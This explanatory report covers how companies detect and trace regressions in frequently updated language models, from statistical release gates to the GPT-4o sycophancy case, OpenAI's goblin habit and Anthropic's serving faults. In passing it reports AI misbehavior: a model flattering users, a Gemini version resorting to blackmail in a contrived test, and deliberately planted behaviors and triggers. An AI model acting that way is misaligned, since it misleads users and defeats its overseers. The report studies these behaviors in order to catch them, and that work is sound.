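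These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same document are not, because a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, so the test would need about nine times as many questions for the same precision. Kotawala found a more extreme case when comparing two models on a test covering 14 subjects. The gap between the models came largely from particular subjects, and accounting for this raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621. A company that writes 1,000 variations on 50 questions may therefore have much less evidence than 1,000 independent questions would provide.

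An automated test with 1,300 questions can fit into a five-hour cycle, so automated testing is the most practical way to check frequent updates. But the test covers only the questions someone put in it. The company could add recent user requests and send them to both the old and new versions. Because a user normally reacts to only one answer, another model or a paid reviewer would have to compare the two.

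### Testing a version against itself

A company can check its test by repeatedly running it twice on the same version and comparing the results. Since the model is the same, any difference must come from chance or from the test itself. If differences are significant at the 5% level in much more than 5% of these comparisons, the company is underestimating the noise in its test.

Kaplan's test passed this check. On the self-interest questions, it gave false positives for 2 of the 40 versions, the 5% expected by chance. Kaplan also had a second model grade the same replies twice, and found that inconsistent grading accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models, so adding questions would help more than finding a better grader.

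The check also shows the smallest change the test can detect, which is 2.8 standard errors at 5% significance and 80% power (the sum of the two z values). With Kaplan's self-interest questions, the test could detect a fall of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on. With the smaller set of harmful requests, it could detect only falls of 11 to 23 points. A company that used the harmful requests could easily miss a 10-point fall and announce that refusals had not changed.

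A self-comparison should also include the differences between servers that affected Kaplan's readings. A company that runs both halves on one server will overestimate its test's precision.

### Too many measures, checked too often

Companies track many behaviors at once. Suppose a company tracks 200 measures, such as refusals, coding errors and complaints in each language, and tests each one for a change at the 5% significance level after every release. Even if an update changes nothing, about 10 measures will appear to have changed. With a release every five hours, or about 34 a week, that makes about 340 false alarms a week. About half will look like regressions, so engineers will have about 24 a day to investigate.

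The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 200 measures is then tested at 0.025%, and the chance of any false alarm from a harmless release is at most 5%. But the stricter threshold makes real regressions harder to detect. With 2,940 answers from each version, the chance of detecting a fall in a score from 80% to 77% is only about 20%, compared with 80% before the correction. Restoring that 80% chance of detection takes about 7,600 answers per version. If the company also wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a whole week of releases, it needs about 10,600, or nearly 11 days of data from the invented canary.

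Some less strict methods limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. A company can also repeat each test that raises an alarm, using new answers. At the 5% level, this would cut the 340 weekly false alarms to about 17. But if each test has an 80% chance of catching a real regression, the chance that both catch it is only 64%.

Tracking a single overall score would avoid most false alarms, but it can miss a regression that affects only one kind of request. Suppose 5% of requests are medical, and an update lowers the success rate on those from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls by 1 point, so the company would need about 25,600 answers from each version to notice. If it tests medical answers separately, it needs about 79 of them from each version, which it would find among roughly 1,600 answers. Even with a Bonferroni correction for testing 20 subjects,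 about 3,000 answers would be enough. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's experiment, an overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change, even though some had clearly become worse.

Checking the same measure repeatedly also causes false alarms, because the usual formulas assume a single look at the end. An engineer might check a canary release every hour and stop the test as soon as something looks wrong. With ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

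*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that engineers at Netflix had a habit of repeatedly checking results during a test. It presents tests that keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level no matter how often anyone checks. A large regression can end a canary test almost immediately, while a smaller one takes longer. The test also stops once it can show that any remaining difference is too small to matter. The drawback is a stricter threshold, which requires more data. In Kotawala's analysis of a test with 12,032 questions, allowing for continuous checking multiplied the required number of questions by 2.15.

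Lindon and colleagues also compare more than averages. The average delay before a video starts can stay the same while the longest delays get longer, which hurts people with slow connections. A language model's average rating could also stay level while a few users get much worse answers. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments*, a 2022 paper on the same kind of test, reports that adjusting for known differences between the groups shortened a streaming canary.

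Some newer release gates allow for tests with too little data. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, fails a new version only if the decline is statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes the version only if the test was large enough to catch such a decline. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), designed for systems that look up documents before answering, uses a default margin of 3 points and sends close comparisons to a person instead of releasing the new version automatically. Human review is sensible for monthly releases, but a company that releases five versions a day might need someone reviewing unclear results around the clock.

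### Slow decline and fixed baselines

A gate that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If every release lowers the success rate by 0.2 points, detecting the first drop, from 80% to 79.8%, would take about 630,000 answers from each version, so in practice every release passes. After a week of releases every five hours, the rate has fallen by almost 7 points, to about 73%. If the company still has the version from the start of the week, it can detect that fall by comparing that version with the latest one, using only about 620 answers from each.

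Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic programs that their makers keep updating. An update could be up to 5 points worse on one measure of accuracy if it was better on another. In one simulation, the proposed updates got slightly worse over time. When each update only had to be acceptable compared with the last approved version, the share of sick patients the program identified fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. When each had to be acceptable compared with the original, the share ended at 77.9%.

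But comparing updates only with the original can let a program lose earlier improvements. In another simulation, the updates first improved the program and then alternated between making it worse and making it better. After the early gains, bad updates could pass as long as they were not much worse than the original. The program ended up identifying 74.9% of sick patients under this policy and 79.9% under one that compared each update with every version approved so far.

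Stricter approval also delays good updates. In a simulation where every proposed update was a large improvement, approving all of them immediately gave an average detection rate of 79.0%, compared with 75.3% under the strictest policy. Feng and colleagues concede that the policies they designed to limit errors cannot do so indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that an automatic policy could approve quick updates while experts carry out a full review every couple of years. A company that updates a chatbot every few hours could similarly run quick tests on each release and a thorough comparison against an old version every week or month.

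The company should rerun the old version for each comparison, on the same servers and with the same grader as the new one, because the old version's saved scores may reflect conditions that have since changed. The company should also update the test questions as people start using the model for new things. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling errors over a series of updates assume the data do not change over time.

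### Finding the point where results changed

Large software companies also look for regressions in the whole history of their test results. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how the database company MongoDB does this. A change-point method searches a series of results, one for each version, for shifts in the typical level.

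Suppose eight versions in a row score 80, 81, 79, 80, 77, 76, 78 and 77. The average is 78.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 22. Splitting the series after the fourth version gives two halves that average 80 and 77, and the squared distances from those averages add up to 4. The method subtracts a penalty for each split so that it doesn't divide the series at every small fluctuation. Here it would report a change at the fifth version if the penalty were below 18.

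This suits frequent releases because it pools the results of several versions. In the invented canary, each version gets only about 208 ratings, but 14 versions together get about 2,900. If a fault persists from one version to the next, the company can compare the 14 versions before it appeared with the 14 after. The company still has to wait three days, but it doesn't have to keep any one version in use that long.

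*Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of these methods on speed measurements from MongoDB, SAP and Oracle. Experts had marked the changes they thought worth investigating. With default settings, the methods averaged 0.70 on a scale where 1 means finding every marked change with no false alarms. The best possible settings raised the average to 0.90, but choosing them required knowing the experts' answers, so a company should expect a lower score. The five experts who examined each series of measurements all agreed on only 618 of the 5,815 changes that at least one of them marked.

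Costa and colleagues suggest that these methods have more trouble finding slow trends, because most of them look for periods when the level is fairly steady. A company worried about slow decline would therefore still need to compare new versions with an old one.

Meta has used change-point detection on a much larger scale. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitors about 800,000 series of measurements. Ordinary change-point methods would have produced a false-positive rate of 99.7%, largely because server failures, bursts of traffic and other temporary problems look like regressions. FBDetect compares recent data with a baseline of a week or more, and often waits to see whether a change lasts. On one of Meta's largest platforms, it uses three hours of data to check for large increases in processor use. For very small increases, it uses four hours of data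 and then waits another six hours.

Programmers make thousands of changes to that platform every workday, so frequent updates don't rule out catching small regressions. But Meta can measure each small section of a program separately, which reduces the noise. Yoon and colleagues estimate that detection would otherwise take 100 to 10,000 times as long. A company can separate a language model's results by subject or type of request, but it can't divide the weights into sections that each do one job. Processor use is also much easier to measure than whether an answer was honest or helpful.

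None of these methods will find a fault that no measure covers. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 public incidents involving automated systems and classified 53% as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and one researcher assembled it, so the percentage may not apply to AI models in general. But how long such faults go unnoticed depends on when someone complains or decides to look, and collecting more ratings may not shorten that time.

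## Tracing a behavior to a change in training

A company that has noticed a regression still has to find the cause. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such searches. In the first, it gave only an early assessment of why an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users. In the second, a series of models kept mentioning goblins, and OpenAI traced the habit to a particular reward.

### Three improvements that may have combined badly

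The GPT-4o update changed how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have led the model to flatter users.

OpenAI's account gives the most detail about a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the reward probably encouraged agreement too. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

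Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a fault. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 1.2 points. The honest answer still leads by 1.8 points after one change and by 0.6 after two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and training starts to favor it. Tests of each change alone, or even of each pair, would have found nothing wrong.

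It is uncertain whether GPT-4o's flattery arose this way. OpenAI published its account on May 2, 2025, four days after it began withdrawing the update. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention memory or newer data. Neither document describes the most direct test, which would be to retrain the model without one of the changes and see whether the flattery disappeared.

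### Why the review let it through

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B tests looked good too, because the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had trained the model partly to earn better thumbs ratings, so the flattery that earned them in training was likely to improve the test results as well. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely without exposing the problem.

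The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test scores and positive reactions from users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation describes a more explicit warning. The new version, called HH internally, did best in A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. According to OpenAI, however, testers worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, the company trusted its usage figures over its testers.

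OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained about an oddly overfamiliar tone after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The counts showed that the habit was real and roughly when it had grown, but they did not seem alarming.

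The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of them, Nerdy, had a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

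The prompt could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful may mention goblins. But mentions also seemed to rise from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect that training was involved. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same ruled out the possibility that some subjects, such as fantasy games, led to both more mentions of goblins and higher scores.

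The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the data sets. A reward unaffected by creatures would have done so in about half. OpenAI does not give the number of data sets, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference could be chance.

This still did not explain why goblins appeared in replies without the Nerdy prompt, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present. So OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled with the prompt, they would also roughly triple without it, starting from a lower level. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

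Training on the model's own writing probably strengthened the habit. OpenAI includes some model-written responses in its data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, so responses that mentioned goblins could teach a later model to mention them more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but too late to keep GPT-5.5 from learning the habit.

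The evidence is consistent, but it does not include a controlled comparison of the same model trained with and without the reward. Mentions dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but removing its prompt alone could have caused the drop.

OpenAI also had advantages that it lacked with GPT-4o. It could count uses of "goblin" automatically, whereas someone has to judge whether an answer is flattering. The word was concentrated in a small, labeled group of replies, and OpenAI still had responses from training to rescore or compare. Even so, about four months passed between the first count and the end of the Nerdy personality. A company releasing a checkpoint every five hours would have released more than 500 in that time.

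### How many training runs it takes

If the company cannot find a cause in its records, it has to experiment. Suppose an update combines five changes, A to E, and the new model flatters users.

With bisection, engineers first train a version with only A, B and C. If it flatters users, the cause is among those three, and if not, it is D or E. If only one change is responsible, they find it in at most three runs. Removing each change in turn takes five runs. Adding every pair of changes to the old model takes ten, because 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. Testing every combination takes 30, because there are 2⁵, or 32, ways to include or leave out each change, and the company already has two of them, the old model and the full update.

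| Method | Runs for 5 changes | Runs for 10 changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 3 | 4 | Other contributors, if several changes act together |
| Removing each change in turn | 5 | 10 | Changes that can each cause the fault alone |
| Adding every pair | 10 | 45 | Faults that need three or more changes |
| Trying every combination | 32 | 1,024 | Nothing, if each result is reliable |

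Suppose that A, C and D together produce flattery, but no two of them do. Engineers using bisection would find flattery with A to D but not with A to C, so they would blame D. If they had listed the changes in a different order, they might have blamed A or C. Adding the changes in pairs would not produce the flattery. Removing one change at a time works best here, because the flattery disappears when A, C or D is removed and remains when B or E is removed.

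Removing one change at a time would still miss A and C if each could cause flattery alone, but engineers could find them by adding each change to the old model by itself. Doing both sets of tests takes ten runs, which seems a reasonable compromise, though it can still miss more complicated combinations. A company with enough chips can do all ten runs at once, whereas each step of bisection has to wait for the previous one.

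Each run usually requires training a model again. In reinforcement learning, a change to the reward affects which responses the model gives, and those responses determine what it learns next, so engineers cannot subtract the change's effect from the finished weights. They can use saved checkpoints instead of retraining only if the company added the changes one after another.

Frequent updates based on user feedback make it harder to isolate the effect of any one update. To find out what Tuesday's update did, a company can repeat the week's training without it. But the feedback from Wednesday onward came from people using a model that included Tuesday's update, and the company cannot know how they would have reacted to a version it never released.

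Chance can also affect the result. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small model three times with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices during training. A deliberately planted behavior appeared in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. If engineers did every run three times to allow for this, removing each of five changes in turn would take 15 runs, and trying every combination would take 96.

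### Narrowing the search by training stage

Testing checkpoints from different stages of training can rule out many possible causes before anyone retrains a model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The researchers asked the 7-billion-weight version factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training, which teaches a model to favor one response in a pair over the other. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning, the last stage, so the increase came from preference training.

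Blank and colleagues then retrained the model on each main part of the preference data separately. In one part, Qwen3-32B had written all the preferred responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had written all the rejected ones. Training on this part alone produced more sycophancy than training on all the data, while training on the other part produced less than half of the original increase. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, the sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%. With a few training runs, they had traced the fault to the choice of models that wrote the data.

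Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on a range of safety tests. An engineer looking for the cause of a safety problem in these models should therefore probably start with the stages before reinforcement learning, though the researchers caution that the finding may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

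### Searching for the examples responsible

Training-data attribution tries to identify the individual training examples that produced a behavior. An exact answer would require retraining the model many times with different examples left out, which *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls infeasible even for moderately sized models. Researchers therefore estimate the answer instead.

Gradient-based methods compare directions of change in the weights. In a simple version, the score of a training example z for a behavior b is

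score(z, b) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(b)

where L is the model's error in predicting a piece of text, and ∇L is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase that error. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the score is positive, a small training step on z also makes b more likely. Influence functions add a correction for the way the error curves as the weights change, which is expensive to compute. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites findings that influence functions are unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that their estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove examples or change how much weight they get.

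Another approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applied this approach to OLMo 2, which became more willing after preference training to help with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For each of 150 requests, Xiao and Aranguri took one response from before the preference training and one from after it, and subtracted the first response's activations from the second's. They averaged these differences to get a probe, a direction that represents the new behavior. They then calculated the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe.

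Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, out of 378,000, reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs reduced it by 78% but made the model slightly worse at math. The data came from 20 models, and removing everything written by the worst four reduced the behavior most, by 84%. Once the researchers had built the probe, ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that read every pair. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found that simple probes performed about as well as more elaborate methods and ran more than ten times faster.

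In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared four methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and trained a model on the mixture, which made it broadly misaligned. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it selected and retrained the model.

| How the method chose examples to remove | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
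|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients (a type of influence function) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations during training | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |

The language model did best, but the task was easy because a reader can recognize risky financial advice. Even the gradient method, which did little better than random removal, took about two hours on eight high-end chips. Rosser and Lee found that retraining cost more and took longer than any of the searches.

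### Behaviors with no obvious source

The same methods mostly failed when Rosser and Lee applied them to ordinary habits that OLMo 3 had picked up in fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings were valid. Removing the 10% of examples that a method considered most responsible generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", but the model used the phrase just as often after filtering. Stripping the bold markers from all the training data did not reduce bold text either. The only behavior they could reliably reduce was refusing harmful requests.

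They suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as parts of an assistant's personality, and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant data brought them out. For example, training only on coding problems also produced even-handed answers. They used a shortened training process with 1% of the usual data, so a full-scale model might respond differently to filtering.

Sycophancy may be equally hard to filter out. Of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs that Blank and colleagues examined, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by a probe had little effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly across many ordinary responses. If GPT-4o learned flattery in a similar way, OpenAI could have searched its feedback data for a long time without finding an apparent cause.

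Removing data can also mislead engineers about what caused a behavior. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Gemini that got confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing the training answers with a different model's answers removed both behaviors, but dropping the prompts did not. An engineer who tested only removal would have ruled out this data and missed a fix, so replacing suspect data is worth testing as well as removing it.

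Attribution is less developed for reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses to update Composer. Nautiyal taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", partly by giving extra reward to some early responses that contained "QZXBT". The correct attribution was therefore known in advance. In a closely matched experiment, retraining without the extra-reward responses reduced the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

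Several attribution methods ranked the responsible training steps four to five times better than chance, but a ranking based only on the size of each step's gradient, with no information about the behavior, matched or beat them on two of the three seeds. The methods were mostly finding steps where the model learned a lot, whether or not it related to the behavior. When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual responses, the results changed from one seed to another, and even between two sets of responses from the same checkpoint. The most consistent signal came from only the tokens where the behavior occurred, which are easy to identify for a nonsense word but much harder for a tone of voice.

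Some researchers are studying rewards and other training pressures instead of single training examples. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which of these pressures make a trait more common. OpenAI did something similar when it compared reward scores for responses with and without goblins.

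### Checking the data before training

A company could avoid some of this detective work by examining its data before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for concepts that are more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, since training is likely to strengthen them. A developer can then decide which of these the model should learn. One way to block an unwanted concept is to subtract it from the reward:

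r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly a response shows the concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To test this penalty and three other remedies, the researchers altered 5% of the training data to teach a model unwanted traits, including overconfidence and one they named "Goblin Weave". The remedies substantially reduced the traits, though filtering out individual words was less reliable for broad traits.

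Ai2 (2026), which develops OLMo, describes how Goodfire applied this kind of analysis to real preference data. Goodfire traced part of a decline in safety to pairs whose preferred response complied with a harmful request. It also predicted a change that nobody would have tested for, which was that the model would become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The work required the individual preference pairs, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes. A company can keep all of these for its own models, but it has to do so for every update it might later need to investigate.

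### Comparing two checkpoints

When a company does not know what changed, it can compare the old and new models directly, a technique called model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that ordinary evaluations work only if the tester knows what to look for, whereas comparing the models' internal representations can reveal unexpected changes.

One simple version runs the same text through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent with access to these differences correctly identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the test models, but only 30% of its answers earned one of the higher grades for detail. The test models had learned something narrow, such as a love of cats, whereas broad training on ordinary conversations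 left little or no trace. Updates based on a wide range of user feedback are probably closer to the broad training.

A crosscoder is a more elaborate tool that learns a shared dictionary of features from both models' activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to look for features that differ between the models. In ten test cases, with models of 1 to 9 billion weights, the method found features that caused the new behavior, and adjusting those features could reduce the behavior. But researchers had planted the behaviors in these cases too. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that success with such methods depends heavily on how researchers trained the test model, and that regenerating the training data was enough to make the planted behavior harder to read. The published accuracy figures may therefore be a poor guide to how well these methods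 work on a production model.

A company can also have a language model compare the two versions' answers, without examining either model's internals. In the procedure described in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the language model lists the differences between answers to the same prompt, summarizes them, and groups similar ones. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method based on internal features. The approach needs only the two models' answers, so a company could run it on every checkpoint, even at Cursor's pace. If it showed that the new model mentions goblins more often, the company would know to count that word but would still have to work out which training change was responsible.

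## Separating model changes from prompt, settings and serving changes

Searching the training data is wasted effort if the problem came from a change to the prompt, a setting or the serving stack. Users usually can't tell these causes apart. In August 2025, three faults in the serving stack made Claude's answers worse, as described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Some users noticed the drop but wrongly guessed that Anthropic was throttling the model or had quietly swapped it for another, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

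### Three serving faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and customers can use it through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The company wants answers to be equally good everywhere, so its engineers have to check every change to the serving software on each platform. In August 2025 they missed three faults within three weeks.

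| Fault | Began | Models affected | What went wrong | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | From September 4 |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray foreign characters, broken code | By September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Likely words dropped from consideration | September 4 to 12 |

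The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

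The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. Some users therefore got many bad answers in a row while others got none, so their reports seemed to conflict.

The misconfigured TPU servers sometimes assigned a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who asked questions in English saw a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. This fault was the easiest to recognize, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

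The compiler bug was much harder to find. Before Claude picks its next token, the software usually keeps only the most likely candidates, whose probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%. To do this, it has to rank the candidates across many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround.

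On August 26, 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. For example, if the candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the software drops the first, the model picks the second 75% of the time instead of 30%.

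The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Searching through August's changes would have led engineers to the August 26 rewrite, but the faulty method was older. Anthropic eventually replaced that method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

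### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic's normal checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. None of them showed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that puts a wrong symbol in a program may correct it after the program fails to run. A test that checks only the finished program would count this as a success, even though the user waited longer.

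The routing fault also affected too few requests at first to stand out in an average. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of answers from the right servers are bad, compared with 30% from the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate of bad answers rises from 10% to 10.16%. By the formula for comparing two versions, detecting that rise takes about 556,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. With 16% misrouted, the rate rises to 13.2%, and about 1,570 answers from each period are enough.

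If the company records which servers handled each request, it can compare the two groups of servers directly. It then needs only about 59 answers from each group. Even if only 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, roughly 7,400 requests would include 59 of them. The hard part is knowing to compare results by server type.

Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect online complaints with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, it did not immediately link them to that day's load balancing change, which had looked routine.

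Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when and how its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Technical logs can partly solve this problem. If they record which software produced each answer and whether the user complained, engineers can count complaints by server type without reading what users wrote.

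Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company diagnosed the problems gradually. By September 9 it had resolved two separate problems but was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. On September 12 it found that one of the two also affected Opus 3, which needed its own rollback even though the company had rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 eight days earlier. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

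Some outside engineers thought Anthropic should have tested the code more directly. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, complained about an apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks of small pieces of code. Such a test could give the sampling software a fixed list of probabilities and check that it keeps the highest one. This wouldn't require users or a judgment about whether an answer is good, but the test would have to cover many batch sizes and configurations to catch a bug as erratic as this one.

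Anthropic planned to develop evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. This is a good way to isolate serving changes, because if the weights, prompt and settings are fixed and the model's score on the same questions falls by more than chance would explain, something in the serving stack has probably changed.

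### Three changes to Claude Code

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had causes in a different layer, the product built around the models. Anthropic could confirm immediately that its API and the systems that run its models were unaffected. This narrowed the search to the product, where the company eventually found the lower reasoning effort, the storage bug and the length limit.

The lower reasoning effort was the default from March 4 until Anthropic restored the higher one on April 7. The storage bug began on March 26, while the lower default was still in place, and was fixed on April 10. None of the three changes was active for the next six days, until the length limit was in effect from April 16 to April 20. The changes also affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

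When Anthropic changed the default reasoning effort to medium, it knew from its tests that results were slightly worse at that level, and it explained the change in a message inside the program. After users complained, it added notices and a more visible selector, but most people kept the default. Changing a default therefore changes behavior for most users, even when they can easily change it back. Different defaults can also distort comparisons between models. Claude Code now runs Opus 4.7 at a higher default effort than other models, so a programmer who compares Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 at their default settings is comparing different effort levels as well as different weights.

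Anthropic keeps recent prompts in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper and faster. The storage bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, which prevented later requests from using the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Their complaints had no obvious connection to Claude's forgetfulness.

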